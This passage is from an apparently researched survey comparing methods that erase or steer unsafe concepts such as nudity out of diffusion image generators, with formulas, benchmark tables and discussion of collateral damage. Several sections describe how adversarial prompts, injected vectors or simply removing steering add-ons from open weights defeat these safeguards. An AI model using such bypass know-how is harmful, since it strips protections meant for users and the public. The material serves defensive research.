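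During generation, SAeUron passes the activations through the autoencoder at every denoising step. Wherever a selected feature f is more active than usual, the program replaces it with

f_new = γ · m_c · f

where γ is negative. If f is 3, m_c is 2 and γ is −1, the new value is −6, so the vector now points away from the concept, and twice as far as it had pointed towards it. The other features stay as they were, and the decoder turns the result back into activations for the next layer.

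### Clean removal or broken pictures

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. A classifier checks whether the erased style or object is gone and whether the others are still recognisable. The figures for the other methods come from the benchmark's creators.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
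|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

SAeUron has the best balance for styles, but SalUn beats it on all three measures for objects. UCE's results depend heavily on the test, since in its own paper erasing an object hardly affected the others.

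The benchmark doesn't measure whether the pictures still look right. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for defects such as grey blobs. It found them in 57% of images after SAeUron had erased an object, compared with 2% of images from the unmodified model. The likely cause is the negative multiplier. The original activation vectors have lengths around 100, but some of the altered ones reach 1,000, and the later layers weren't trained on such inputs.

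Their remedy uses the autoencoder only to locate the concept. Wherever a selected feature is active, and in the neighboring cells, the program replaces the activation vector with one from a random location elsewhere in the same image, so every vector comes from the denoiser itself. The share of defective images fell to 16%, and the object was gone in 85% of images, compared with 87% for SAeUron in the same tests. For dogs, the share of defective images fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

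The automatic judge may even have undercounted defects. Cassano and colleagues also tried the replacement on *SAEmnesia* (2025), a variant that trains the autoencoder with labels so that each concept gets its own feature. In a sample of 150 images, most of the 18 human judges saw defects in 91% of SAEmnesia's images and 10% of those with replacement, while the automatic judge found them in 40% and 14%.

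Cassano and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts and found 743 with the original model, 18 with SAeUron and 21 with replacement. Both methods left far fewer than the retraining methods Pham and colleagues tested, which started from the same count of 743. NudeNet can classify a ruined image as safe, so SAeUron's low count could partly reflect damage. Damage probably isn't the main explanation, though, because replacement did about as well and caused far fewer defects in the object tests.

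Studies disagree on how well SAeUron resists adversarial prompts. Cywiński and Deja found that an automatic search for such prompts barely reduced its success. When Cassano and colleagues ran the same kind of search on erased objects, the share of images without the object fell from 84% to 34%, and with replacement it fell to 28%.

### Subtracting the unsafe direction

Safe Latent Diffusion, the steering method that Schramowski and colleagues published with the I2P prompts, works on the noise predictions and needs no additional network. At each step the denoiser makes a third prediction, e(u), from a description of unwanted content. The default description lists 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The sampler then subtracts a safety term γ inside the usual guidance formula:

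e = e(∅) + s · [e(c) − e(∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [e(u) − e(∅)]

μ = min(1, r · |e(c) − e(u)|) if e(c) − e(u) < λ, and 0 otherwise

The program calculates μ separately for each cell of the latent. The threshold λ determines where steering applies, and r sets its strength. The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes a factor capped at 1.

In the earlier guidance example, the cell's prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and the guided value is 0.95. If the unsafe prediction e(u) is 0.32, the prompt's prediction is below it, so the rule applies. With r = 1,000, the factor μ reaches its cap of 1, γ is 0.12, and the guided value drops to 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05. If e(u) is 0.26, the prompt's prediction is higher by 0.04, which exceeds λ = 0.01, so the rule leaves the cell at 0.95. Ordinary negative prompting has no such test and pushes every cell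 away from the unwanted content.

Two further controls limit changes to the picture. A warm-up period lets the general composition form before steering begins, and a momentum term strengthens the correction in cells where the correction keeps pushing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues combined these controls into four settings. The table gives the share of I2P images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged.

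| Setting | Steps before steering | λ | All I2P prompts | Sexual content | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | n/a | n/a | 39% | 35% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 23% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 14% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 9% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 6% | 18.76 |
| Negative prompt | n/a | n/a | 18% | 12% | n/a |

The medium setting tends to put a naked figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones produce something closer to a dress. In the test with country names, the strong setting reduced the average share of nude images from 35% to about 9%, and Japan's from over 75% to 12%. For sexual content, strong steering did slightly better than ESD's best result of 12% on the same prompts, though a different laboratory measured the ESD figure.

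Schramowski and colleagues say that people slightly preferred the steered images, citing the 64% of judgements that rated the maximum setting's images as good as the originals or better. That 64% includes ties, so if 27% of the judgements were ties, people had no preference either way.

Steering works only if the model has learned to represent the content it should avoid, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data. Their advice conflicts with the case for data filtering. Yet steering also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, perhaps because enough inappropriate images passed the filter or because its text encoder was trained on unfiltered data.

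### Checking the picture as it forms

An outside network can supply the missing knowledge. At any step, the program can estimate the finished picture by solving the noise formula for x₀:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · e) / √αₜ

Early estimates are blurred but already show the general layout. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, decode the estimate into an image and use CLIP to measure its similarity h to a description of the unwanted content. If h reaches a threshold η, the sampler shifts the estimate in the direction that lowers the similarity fastest:

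x̂₀ → x̂₀ − g · ∇log h(x̂₀) if h(x̂₀) ≥ η

The step size is g. The sampler changes nothing below the threshold, both to protect harmless pictures and because CLIP is least reliable there. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues report that the sampler is competitive with retraining methods at reducing explicit content and has a negligible effect on pictures that need no correction. They suggest that an independent body could provide the classifier, so that the model's developer would not be the only one deciding what counts as harmful. Any classifier with a computable gradient will work.

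Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, look at the same estimates but correct the prompt's text vectors. CLIP turns the estimate into a vector z, and the program compares it with a library of vectors uₖ for prohibited concepts:

loss = Σₖ max(0, cos(z, uₖ) − τ)

With τ = 0.19, a similarity of 0.25 adds 0.06 to the loss, and a similarity of 0.15 adds nothing. As soon as the loss is positive, the program reduces it by adjusting a low-rank correction to the text vectors, then restarts from the same initial noise. It does this at most three or five times, depending on the setting. A larger limit suppresses more and slows down only the prompts that trigger a correction. But the program checks for violations only in the first ten steps of each attempt, so it would miss anything that CLIP cannot recognise by then.

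Sakurai and colleagues found that their method produced less nudity than Safe Latent Diffusion on four sets of adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against such prompts, produced even less, but its FID on everyday captions was 44.6, compared with 12.9 for the stronger setting of their method.

### Steering part of the picture

Safe Latent Diffusion can vary its correction from cell to cell, but it uses the same direction for everything on its list. Kil and colleagues argue that such a broad direction is either too weak to remove a particular kind of content or strong enough to distort harmless parts of the image. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, divides a concept into families and pairs each with a safe alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person".

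The program first measures the angle between the push of the user's prompt and the push of the unwanted concept. Once they point in similar enough directions, steering switches on and stays on. Attention maps for keywords and example images then show which cells belong to which family, and the program changes the guided prediction only in those cells:

e_safe = e + s_h · Σ_f M_f · (d_safe,f − d_harm,f)

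M_f is the mask for family f, s_h is the strength, and each d is the difference between the prediction with a description and the empty-prompt prediction. The example images help when a metaphorical prompt mentions nothing unsafe but still produces a recognisably unsafe picture. Kil and colleagues report better suppression than any other training-free method, and results comparable to retraining. Their evaluation uses a vision-language model that classifies irrelevant or broken images separately, so a method cannot score well by ruining pictures.

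Closed services have another reason to edit a region instead of withholding the picture. When a service refuses a prompt, users know they have hit the filter and can keep rewording the prompt until the refusals stop. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore locates the harmful part, removes it and returns the rest, which gives users less information about where the limit lies.

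### From removable code to changed weights

The main advantage of these methods over weight edits is flexibility. An operator can give an adult artist the weak setting and a child the maximum one on the same model, or add a new term to the list without retraining. Errors are also easy to reverse, whereas undoing a weight edit that spoils other pictures requires restoring the old weights.

In exchange, every picture takes longer to generate. Cywiński and Deja put SAeUron's extra time at 10%, but Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, measured 73% on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. At their assumed price of $4 an hour for a graphics processor, that extra time costs about $560 per million images. This would be a noticeable expense for a large service, but it is unlikely to determine which method the service uses.

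The bigger weakness is that anyone can bypass these methods when the model's weights are open. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) points out that autoencoder methods don't store the forgetting in the model's parameters. Running the model without the autoencoder restores the original behaviour, as does leaving out the steering terms above.

Some of these corrections can also serve as training targets. ESD trains on a simple form of steering, without Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold or warm-up, and Concept Acupuncturist trains on corrections made with autoencoder features. In principle, a developer could also train a denoiser to reproduce the output of the other steering methods, but their published versions all run during generation.

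Xiahou and colleagues start with four public autoencoders, each for a different cross-attention block of SDXL-Turbo. They score the features much as SAeUron does, choose the block with the highest-scoring one, and keep every feature in that block with at least a fifth of the top score. One feature was enough to remove nudity, but no single feature fully removed churches. The program runs prompts through the model once, records what enters the block, and uses the autoencoder to calculate what should come out with the concept's features reversed. It then trains only that block:

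loss = mean ‖B(x) − y*‖² + λ · mean ‖B(x′) − y′‖²

B is the block, x is an input from a prompt containing the concept, and y* is the corrected output. The second term preserves the original outputs y′ for harmless inputs x′. Training takes about 11 minutes because it doesn't require generating images. The developer then discards the autoencoder, and the finished model runs at its original speed.

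The table gives the share of images without nudity and the FID for harmless prompts, measured against the original model's images. ConceptPrune switches off neurons linked to the concept.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo, four steps | FID | SDXL | FID | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 25% | 59.8 | 62% | 63.5 | 77% | 102.1 |
| UCE | 31% | 37.0 | 52% | 138.9 | 81% | 96.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 71% | 45.8 | 100% | 258.8 | 70% | 91.4 |
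| SAeUron | 25% | 34.6 | 64% | 26.5 | 100% | 310.5 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 98% | 39.1 | 99% | 45.7 | 96% | 93.6 |

Concept Acupuncturist is the only method that removed nearly all nudity from all three models without an extreme FID. SAeUron removed all of it from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its FID of 310 means harmless pictures changed beyond recognition. Xiahou and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and SAeUron's developers designed it for styles and objects, so better settings might have made the difference smaller.

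The method sometimes removed the whole person instead of adding clothes, because its target doesn't specify a replacement. Parachutes remained in 54% of the four-step images, probably because the concept is spread over many features. Nudity and Van Gogh's style belong to different blocks, so a developer can erase both by combining two separately trained blocks. Churches and parachutes share a block, and erasing both reduced the success rate for churches from 80% to 64%.

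On 1,000 adversarial prompts, nudity appeared in 17% of SDXL-Turbo's images after Concept Acupuncturist was applied, compared with 42% for the unmodified model, 12% for SAeUron and 6% for ConceptPrune. Writing the correction into the weights therefore didn't make it harder to defeat with these prompts, but it did remove the option of deleting the add-on, which was the purpose. Xiahou and colleagues' threat model explicitly excludes anyone who modifies the weights after release.

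## Training the model against inputs that bring the concept back

Adversarial prompts can defeat most erasure methods, because these methods train on the concept's name while other inputs can produce the same picture. Adversarial training, a technique from image classification, searches for such inputs during training and changes the weights until those inputs no longer produce the concept. RECE does something similar, but calculates new cross-attention matrices directly. The defences below instead train the weights gradually, and can change the whole denoiser or the text encoder.

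### One problem inside another

Let θ be the weights under training, c the concept's name and c′ another input close to c. The objective has two levels:

outer: min over θ of L_erase(θ, c*)

inner: c* = the c′ near c with the lowest L_recover(θ, c′)

The inner step finds an input that still makes the current model draw the concept. The outer step trains the weights so that this input no longer does so, usually with a version of ESD's loss. The program alternates between the steps because each change to the weights can block old inputs but still allow new ones.

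Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use one loss to search for adversarial inputs and another to train the model. Classic adversarial training uses a single loss, which the search raises and the training lowers. Here, a single loss would steer the search toward the input that makes erasure fail by the largest margin, and that input might not make the model generate the concept.

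Their method is called AdvUnlearn. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) introduced RACE in the same month. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) followed with S-GRACE, and *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduced a method of the same name. All four papers report results against the same automatic attack, which has access to the model's weights and searches for inputs that bring nudity back. The table gives each paper's own figures, with plain ESD as the model before hardening.

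| Defence | Part it changes | Recovery rate, ESD | Recovery rate, hardened | FID, ESD | FID, hardened | CLIP score, ESD | CLIP score, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 73.2% | 21.1% | 18.2 | 19.3 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
| RACE | Denoiser | 80% | 47% | 18.9 | 25.2 | 0.793 | 0.745 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 80% | 12.7% | 14.4 | 15.0 | 30.1 | 29.4 |
| AEGIS | Denoiser | 73.2% | 8.5% | 18.2 | 17.4 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

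The papers use different scales for the CLIP score and different sets of images for FID, so both measures are comparable only within a row.

### AdvUnlearn: hardening the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues first added the inner step to ESD and trained the denoiser as usual. The recovery rate fell, but image quality fell with it. They then added a term that holds the model's predictions for harmless prompts near the original ones:

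L_erase = L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · mean over k of ‖e_new(k) − e_old(k)‖²

Here k is one of 243 prompts, each asking for a photo of some object. This term restored most of the quality but removed most of the protection. Only training the text encoder instead produced both a low recovery rate and usable images.

| Training | Part trained | Recovery rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
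| ESD with the inner step | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| Inner step and harmless prompts | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| Inner step and harmless prompts (AdvUnlearn) | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

ESD on the text encoder has the lowest recovery rate in the table, but its FID is more than three times the original model's 16.7, so worse image quality probably accounts for much of the drop in recovery.

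Zhang and colleagues chose the text encoder because it has fewer weights than the denoiser, other researchers had found that it controls much of a picture's content, and one hardened encoder can serve several models. It probably also helps that every prompt passes through the encoder, so a change there can affect any wording the search might try.

The 21.1% recovery rate depends on choices that have little to do with the search. The researchers had a language model remove harmless prompts that might lead to nudity. Without that filter, the recovery rate was 38.0%, with almost the same FID. Presumably the unfiltered prompts trained the encoder to preserve some of what the other term was erasing. The weight γ matters as much. At 0.1 the recovery rate was 13.2% and the CLIP score 0.282, while at 0.7 they were 36.6% and 0.300. The default is 0.3, and a developer who cares more about preventing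 nudity than about prompt fit could choose a lower value.

The hardened encoder also works in other models without further training, though less well in models that differ more from the original. It cut the recovery rate from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% and from 83.1% to 43.0% in two versions that other people had modified.

### RACE: hardening the area around a word

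RACE leaves the text encoder alone and trains the denoiser, with a much cheaper inner step. Yin and colleagues put the total training time at 72 minutes, compared with 1,170 for AdvUnlearn. The method treats the concept as a small region around its text vector c:

loss = ‖e_new(c + δ) − target(c)‖²

The inner step chooses the shift δ, within a fixed limit on the size of each entry. The target is the same as ESD's and depends only on the unshifted vector. Kim and colleagues also tried using the shifted vector in the target, but this raised the FID from 25.2 to 33.1, and the model produced slightly more nudity on ordinary prompts.

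Nudity could still be recovered in nearly half of the tests, and other prohibited content was even harder to suppress. The recovery rate fell only from 79% to 68% for violence and from 85% to 80% for illegal acts. For Van Gogh's style, it fell from 36% to 4% with hardly any loss of quality. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results differ because ESD changes only cross-attention for a style but the other layers for nudity, or because nudity overlaps with more of what the model should keep.

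Attempts to improve the balance between image quality and resistance to recovery improved one but worsened the other. A penalty on changes to the weights lowered the FID from 25.2 to 24.4 but raised the recovery rate from 47% to 62%. Erasing three related words as well lowered the recovery rate by one point but raised the FID to 31.0.

### S-GRACE: a better search in less time

AdvUnlearn is slow and RACE is weak, and Yin and colleagues trace both problems to the inner step. To save time, both methods judge candidate inputs on very few examples, and RACE uses just one per search. The inputs they find can therefore miss much of the concept, and the outer step never trains against the part they miss. Yin and colleagues tested this on a half-erased model by measuring how closely the pictures it made from these inputs matched a description of a nude body. The score was 26.2 with a thorough search,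 23.4 with a search like AdvUnlearn's and 22.6 with one like RACE's.

S-GRACE keeps the low-compute search but adds a term that rewards inputs whose meaning, according to the original text encoder, stays close to the concept's. In the half-erased model, the term raised the score only to 23.4, though at a tenth of the strength that the full method uses for nudity. In the full method, the term cut the recovery rate from 73.9% to 12.7%, but making it five times stronger raised the rate to 37.3%.

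The outer step trains the text encoder without using the denoiser at all. With T for the original encoder, T_new for the new one and sim for the similarity of two vectors, from −1 to 1, the loss is

[1 + sim(T(c), T_new(c*))] + α · [1 − sim(T(c*), T_new(c*))] + β · ‖T(k) − T_new(k)‖²

The first term moves the recovered input c* away from the concept. The second keeps c* fairly near its old position, so that it ends up at something related, such as a clothed person, rather than nonsense. The third preserves keywords k, which a language model lists as terms that often occur with the concept but aren't part of it. Removing either of the last two terms brought the recovery rate to zero and the FID to about 90. The full training takes four minutes.

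Yin and colleagues report an average recovery rate of 8.8%, compared with 16.4% for AdvUnlearn and 30.2% for RACE. These averages include ordinary prompts that were not designed to get around the suppression.

| Test for nudity | AdvUnlearn | RACE | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 7.8% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Search A | 19.7% | 49.0% | 14.8% |
| Search B | 21.1% | 47.0% | 12.7% |
| Search C | 16.9% | 19.7% | 5.6% |
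| Average of all four | 16.4% | 30.2% | 8.8% |
| Average of the three searches | 19.3% | 38.6% | 11.0% |
| FID | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.0 |

Leaving out the ordinary prompts raises all three averages but keeps the order. The lead over RACE is large enough to trust. The lead over AdvUnlearn is less certain, because Yin and colleagues copied its rates for searches A and B from the AdvUnlearn paper without rerunning the tests. On those searches, S-GRACE leads by 7 and 12 of the 142 prompts. Results for the same method differ almost as much between laboratories. For plain ESD, Zhang and colleagues report 71% and 73% on the two searches, while Kim and colleagues report 75% and 80%.

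Measurements of image quality vary even more. For AdvUnlearn, Yin and colleagues measured an FID of 15.0, Zhang and colleagues 19.3, and Sakurai and colleagues 44.6. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises CPE, another hardened method, for substantially degrading ordinary images, but CPE had the best FID of all the nudity defences that Yin and colleagues compared.

Search B still recovered other prohibited content after S-GRACE, including illegal activity in 73% of tests and violence in 38%. On the larger SDXL, where Yin and colleagues trained only one of the two text encoders, S-GRACE cut the nudity rate on ordinary I2P prompts from 11.3% to 5.4%. They report no recovery rate for SDXL under any of the three searches.

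### AEGIS: a different target

Better inputs don't help much if the model trains towards a poor target. Li and colleagues measured how far ESD had moved the denoiser's predictions for several words after erasing "nudity". The predictions for "naked" had shifted clearly, but those for three looser terms had hardly moved. ESD's target uses the push of a single word, which may lie far from the middle of everything people mean by the concept. AEGIS replaces that word with a vector m, which training adjusts so that it approximates this middle:

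target = e_old(∅) − n · [e_old(m) − e_old(∅)]

Much of AEGIS's improvement comes from its target. Adding that target to plain ESD cut the recovery rate from 76.1% to 26.1%, even without training on recovered inputs. The full AEGIS method had a recovery rate of 8.5%, compared with 52.1% when it used the ordinary target.

AEGIS also drops the harmless prompts, on which AdvUnlearn's results depended so heavily. It limits the drift d, the difference between the current and original weights, and does so only when erasure would increase it. With g as the gradient of the erasure loss, each update follows

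g + λ · d, where λ = −ω · (g · d) / ‖d‖² if g · d < 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model had two weights, with d = (1, 0) and g = (−0.6, 0.8). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so g would move the first weight further from its original value. Here g · d = −0.6, and at ω = 1 the sum becomes (0, 0.8). The first weight then stays the same, while the second still changes to erase the concept. Training starts with a small ω to prioritize erasure, then adjusts ω. Keeping ω at 1 throughout gave almost the same FID but raised the recovery rate to 14.1%.

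The AEGIS paper's comparison with AdvUnlearn is misleading. Li and colleagues tested every method on the denoiser, so they list AdvUnlearn at 64.8%, the result for a version its developers had rejected. The FID and CLIP score beside it, however, come from the text-encoder version. That version's figure is 21.1%, which reduces AEGIS's lead on nudity from about 56 points to about 13. On Van Gogh's style AdvUnlearn does better, with 2% in its own paper against 12% for AEGIS.

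AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the same search recovered nudity in 26.8% of tests. Before erasure, the search had succeeded in 97% of tests, even though the model's developers had filtered its training data. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the model's different text encoder and training data, which they think make concepts harder to separate. The method's settings may also suit version 1.4 better.

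At a rate of 8.5%, the search still succeeds on about one prompt in twelve. A user who picked test prompts at random and ran the search on each would need 34 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 3 for plain ESD. Each search takes computing time, so the training slows such a user down, but it doesn't stop one who keeps trying.

### Other kinds of input

Each paper tests its defence against the kinds of input known at the time, nearly all of them text. Zhang and colleagues did use a different search in their main test from the one in training. Their results with the two searches were almost the same, 21.1% and 19.7%, but both searches alter the wording of a prompt.

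These defences do worse when an attacker supplies a vector that no word produces, which requires access to the model. In AdvUnlearn's own paper, such inputs raised its recovery rate for nudity to 39.4%. Yin and colleagues ran this kind of test on four defences.

| Defence | Recovery rate for nudity, vectors in place of words |
|---|---|
| RACE | 71.1% |
| S-GRACE | 59.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 57.8% |
| STEREO | 5.6% |

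All four defences train against vectors of some kind, but only STEREO finds them with the method that this test uses. STEREO did worse than AdvUnlearn on searches A and B, with recovery rates of about 30%. A defence therefore seems to protect best against the search that its own training uses, and a low recovery rate against one search is weak evidence about another. Zhang and colleagues point out that a vector fitted to pictures can make a model draw things it never saw in training, so a successful recovery in the vector test doesn't prove that the concept had survived.

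Hardening the text encoder is unlikely to help against inputs that bypass it, as in the text-free test by Xiang and colleagues. *TEA* (2026), a newer defence of this type, addresses attacks that use full access to the weights to search for inputs, but not attacks that change the weights. It leaves resistance to further training for future work.

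## How the methods compare and what they cost in other images

Most of the comparisons so far came from the developers of one of the methods, who chose the prompts, the detector and the settings. Three groups have each run many methods through the same tests and also checked for damage to harmless images. Chen and colleagues published *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covered the widest range of concepts, and *Erasure or Erosion* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested the most methods.

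| | Chen and colleagues | Moon and colleagues | Komaei Koma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 13 | 7 | 17 |
| Original model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Suppressed content | Nudity, violence, horror | 10 celebrities, 10 artists' styles, 10 items of intellectual property such as cartoon characters, 3 kinds of unsafe content | Nudity |
| Prompts for that content | 5,637 in four sets | 10,000 per concept | 200 from I2P |
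| Harmless images tested | Everyday captions, harmless body parts | Everyday captions, related words | Rewritten I2P prompts, counting, positions, colours |

### How much each method suppresses

The four prompt sets that Chen and colleagues used range from I2P, which rarely names the unsafe content, to a template filled with explicit phrases. A visual question-answering model classified each image as safe or unsafe. The researchers first used each method to suppress all three themes at once, with 14 keywords or images generated from them. They then made versions for nudity alone, using one of two word lists or 20, 200 or 1,000 training images, so some entries below are ranges. The fourth column uses prompts that an automatic search assembled to bring nudity back.

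| Method | Unsafe images removed, three themes | Nudity removed, I2P | Nudity removed, adversarial prompts | FID, three themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 92% | 94–97% | 94% | 33.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80% | 89–91% | 51% | 27.7 |
| Negative prompt | 72% | 82–83% | 6% | 26.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 72–82% | 92% | 22.2 |
| SalUn | 64% | 25–97% | 74% | 24.7 |
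| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58% | 67–68% | 3% | 24.0 |
| Self-Discovery | 56% | 18–84% | 10% | 30.0 |
| MACE | 34% | 65% | 92% | 51.2 |
| Concept ablation | 29% | 47–48% | 4% | 19.3 |
| UCE | 26% | 49–65% | 49% | 33.7 |
| ESD, cross-attention | 8% | 42–48% | 11% | 18.6 |
| SPM | 6% | 6–8% | 1% | 19.4 |
| ESD, other layers | 5% | 64–72% | 44% | 17.8 |

Steering during generation did best on ordinary prompts, but only its maximum setting also worked well against adversarial ones. Among the methods that change the weights, AdvUnlearn did best overall, but it took ten hours to train, compared with about seven minutes for ESD.

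ESD removed about two thirds of nudity when it had only nudity to erase, but almost nothing when it had to erase nudity, violence and horror together. One reason is that it is weak on violence and horror. Even the versions trained for a single theme removed no more than 18% of violent images and 7% of horror images on I2P. Chen and colleagues used each method's recommended settings throughout, and they suspect that ESD needs different settings for each concept.

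That failure also explains ESD's low FID. ESD and SPM removed the fewest unsafe images, so their pictures probably stayed good because the models had hardly changed. Chen and colleagues rank ESD first for image quality and recommend both methods where quality matters most.

The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered its training data. It produced only 4% fewer nude images than version 1.4 across the four sets, and 16% more on the explicit template. Gandikota and colleagues had found that version 2.0 produced about half as many, but they used a different detector and tested only on I2P.

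Moon and colleagues had a language model write prompts for each concept and used Q16 to flag unsafe images. All seven methods worked on celebrities, but unsafe content was much harder to suppress. The share of images showing the erased person fell from 63% to below 9%, and to 0.1% with UCE.

| Method | Unsafe images | Unsafe images, adversarial prompts | Related words still drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
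| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64.7% | 79.6% | 60.9% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 60.3% | 78.0% | 57.1% | 14.0 |
| Concept ablation | 43.8% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 16.4 |
| MACE | 34.4% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 22.2 |
| ESD | 34.3% | 47.6% | 12.4% | 15.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.9% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 17.8 |
| Selective Amnesia | 32.7% | 44.7% | 9.7% | 53.4 |
| Receler | 27.2% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 15.9 |

Even Receler, which adds a small trained module with a mask, left more than a quarter of the images unsafe. Moon and colleagues suggest that such content is harder to remove than a single face because so many different words refer to it. When they translated prompts into five European languages, the original model produced unsafe images for 32% of the prompts and the model edited with MACE did so for 35%, so erasing the English terms did not help in those languages.

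No method led on every criterion. When Moon and colleagues average the ranks over all concepts, UCE comes first and Receler second. However, five of the nine columns in that average measure image quality and accuracy, and only three measure suppression. UCE ranks sixth of seven at removing the target, and it removed almost no unsafe content. The average is therefore a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants to prevent nudity.

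### Why the damage spreads

The weights that produce naked skin also help to produce faces, hands, clothes that follow the shape of a body, and the poses of clothed people. A single layer shows how a change for one concept reaches another. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and c is its input for the unwanted concept. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and η the step size, one training step changes the matrix by

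ΔW = −η · g · cᵀ

The output for another input, p, then changes by

ΔW · p = −η · g · (cᵀp)

The product cᵀp measures how much the two inputs overlap. If both vectors have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8, p receives 80% of the change intended for c, and if they are at right angles, it receives none. A real denoiser has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so this is only a rough guide, but it predicts that erasing a concept will mostly damage concepts close to it.

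Moon and colleagues tested this with the 100 dictionary words closest to each erased concept according to CLIP. Before erasure, the prompt for a banana produced a banana in eight of ten images. After they erased the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, it did so in two of ten with ESD and one of ten with Receler. With MACE, some bananas had the wrong colour. Ten images per word is a small sample, but the average over 100 words also fell for every method in all four categories of concept.

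The closest harmless concept to nudity is a person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that models treated with AdvUnlearn, Adaptive Guided Erasure or STEREO often failed to draw anyone when asked for "a person". They suggest that CLIP uses overlapping regions to encode concepts that appear together. Erasing Van Gogh's style likewise removed stars, and erasing the tench, a fish, removed fresh water.

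Their remedy, ReCARE, collects words that fit example images of the unwanted concept, then discards those too close to the concept, such as "naked", and those unrelated to it. Training then keeps the model's predictions for the remaining words close to the original ones. Kim and colleagues report that this preserved people, stars and fresh water far better than existing methods. In terms of the formula above, ReCARE protects the inputs most at risk, unlike the usual lists of harmless objects, which protect inputs that overlap little with nudity.

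### What goes missing

Suppressing nudity can also remove parts of the body that nobody needs to hide. Chen and colleagues call this excessive erasure and measure it with the genital ratio difference:

GRD = EP_genital − EP_other

Here EP is the erasure proportion for a group of body parts. The first group is breasts, genitalia and buttocks, and the second is feet, armpits and bellies. A high value means the method mostly removes what it should.

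The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored highest, at 12 percentage points, but the maximum setting scored only 4. ESD's cross-attention version scored 10, and its version for the other layers scored about zero. SalUn scored −6, meaning it removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than sexual parts. Chen and colleagues think that training on unsafe pictures led SalUn to associate the whole body with nudity.

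The score has two weaknesses. A method that removes hardly anything can still score well, as SPM did with 6 points. Also, clothing a naked figure should cover the belly and armpits, so losing those isn't always damage. Losing feet is a clearer sign of damage. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that ESD cut detections of exposed female breasts from 283 to 24 (92%), but also cut detections of feet from 81 to 20 (75%).

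Komaei Koma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 200 nudity prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and scored how well each picture fitted the whole new prompt. They also used prompts unrelated to nudity to test composition, which means drawing the requested objects with the right colours, numbers and positions. The middle columns below give changes relative to the original model. The AdvUnlearn row uses the results listed under ADV, which is almost certainly the same method.

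| Method | Nudity removed | Rewritten prompts | Composition | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign, quality version | 100% | −11% | −3% | 18.5 |
| ResAlign, safety version | 100% | −41% | −6% | 18.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −64% | −37% | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −74% | −48% | 23.0 |
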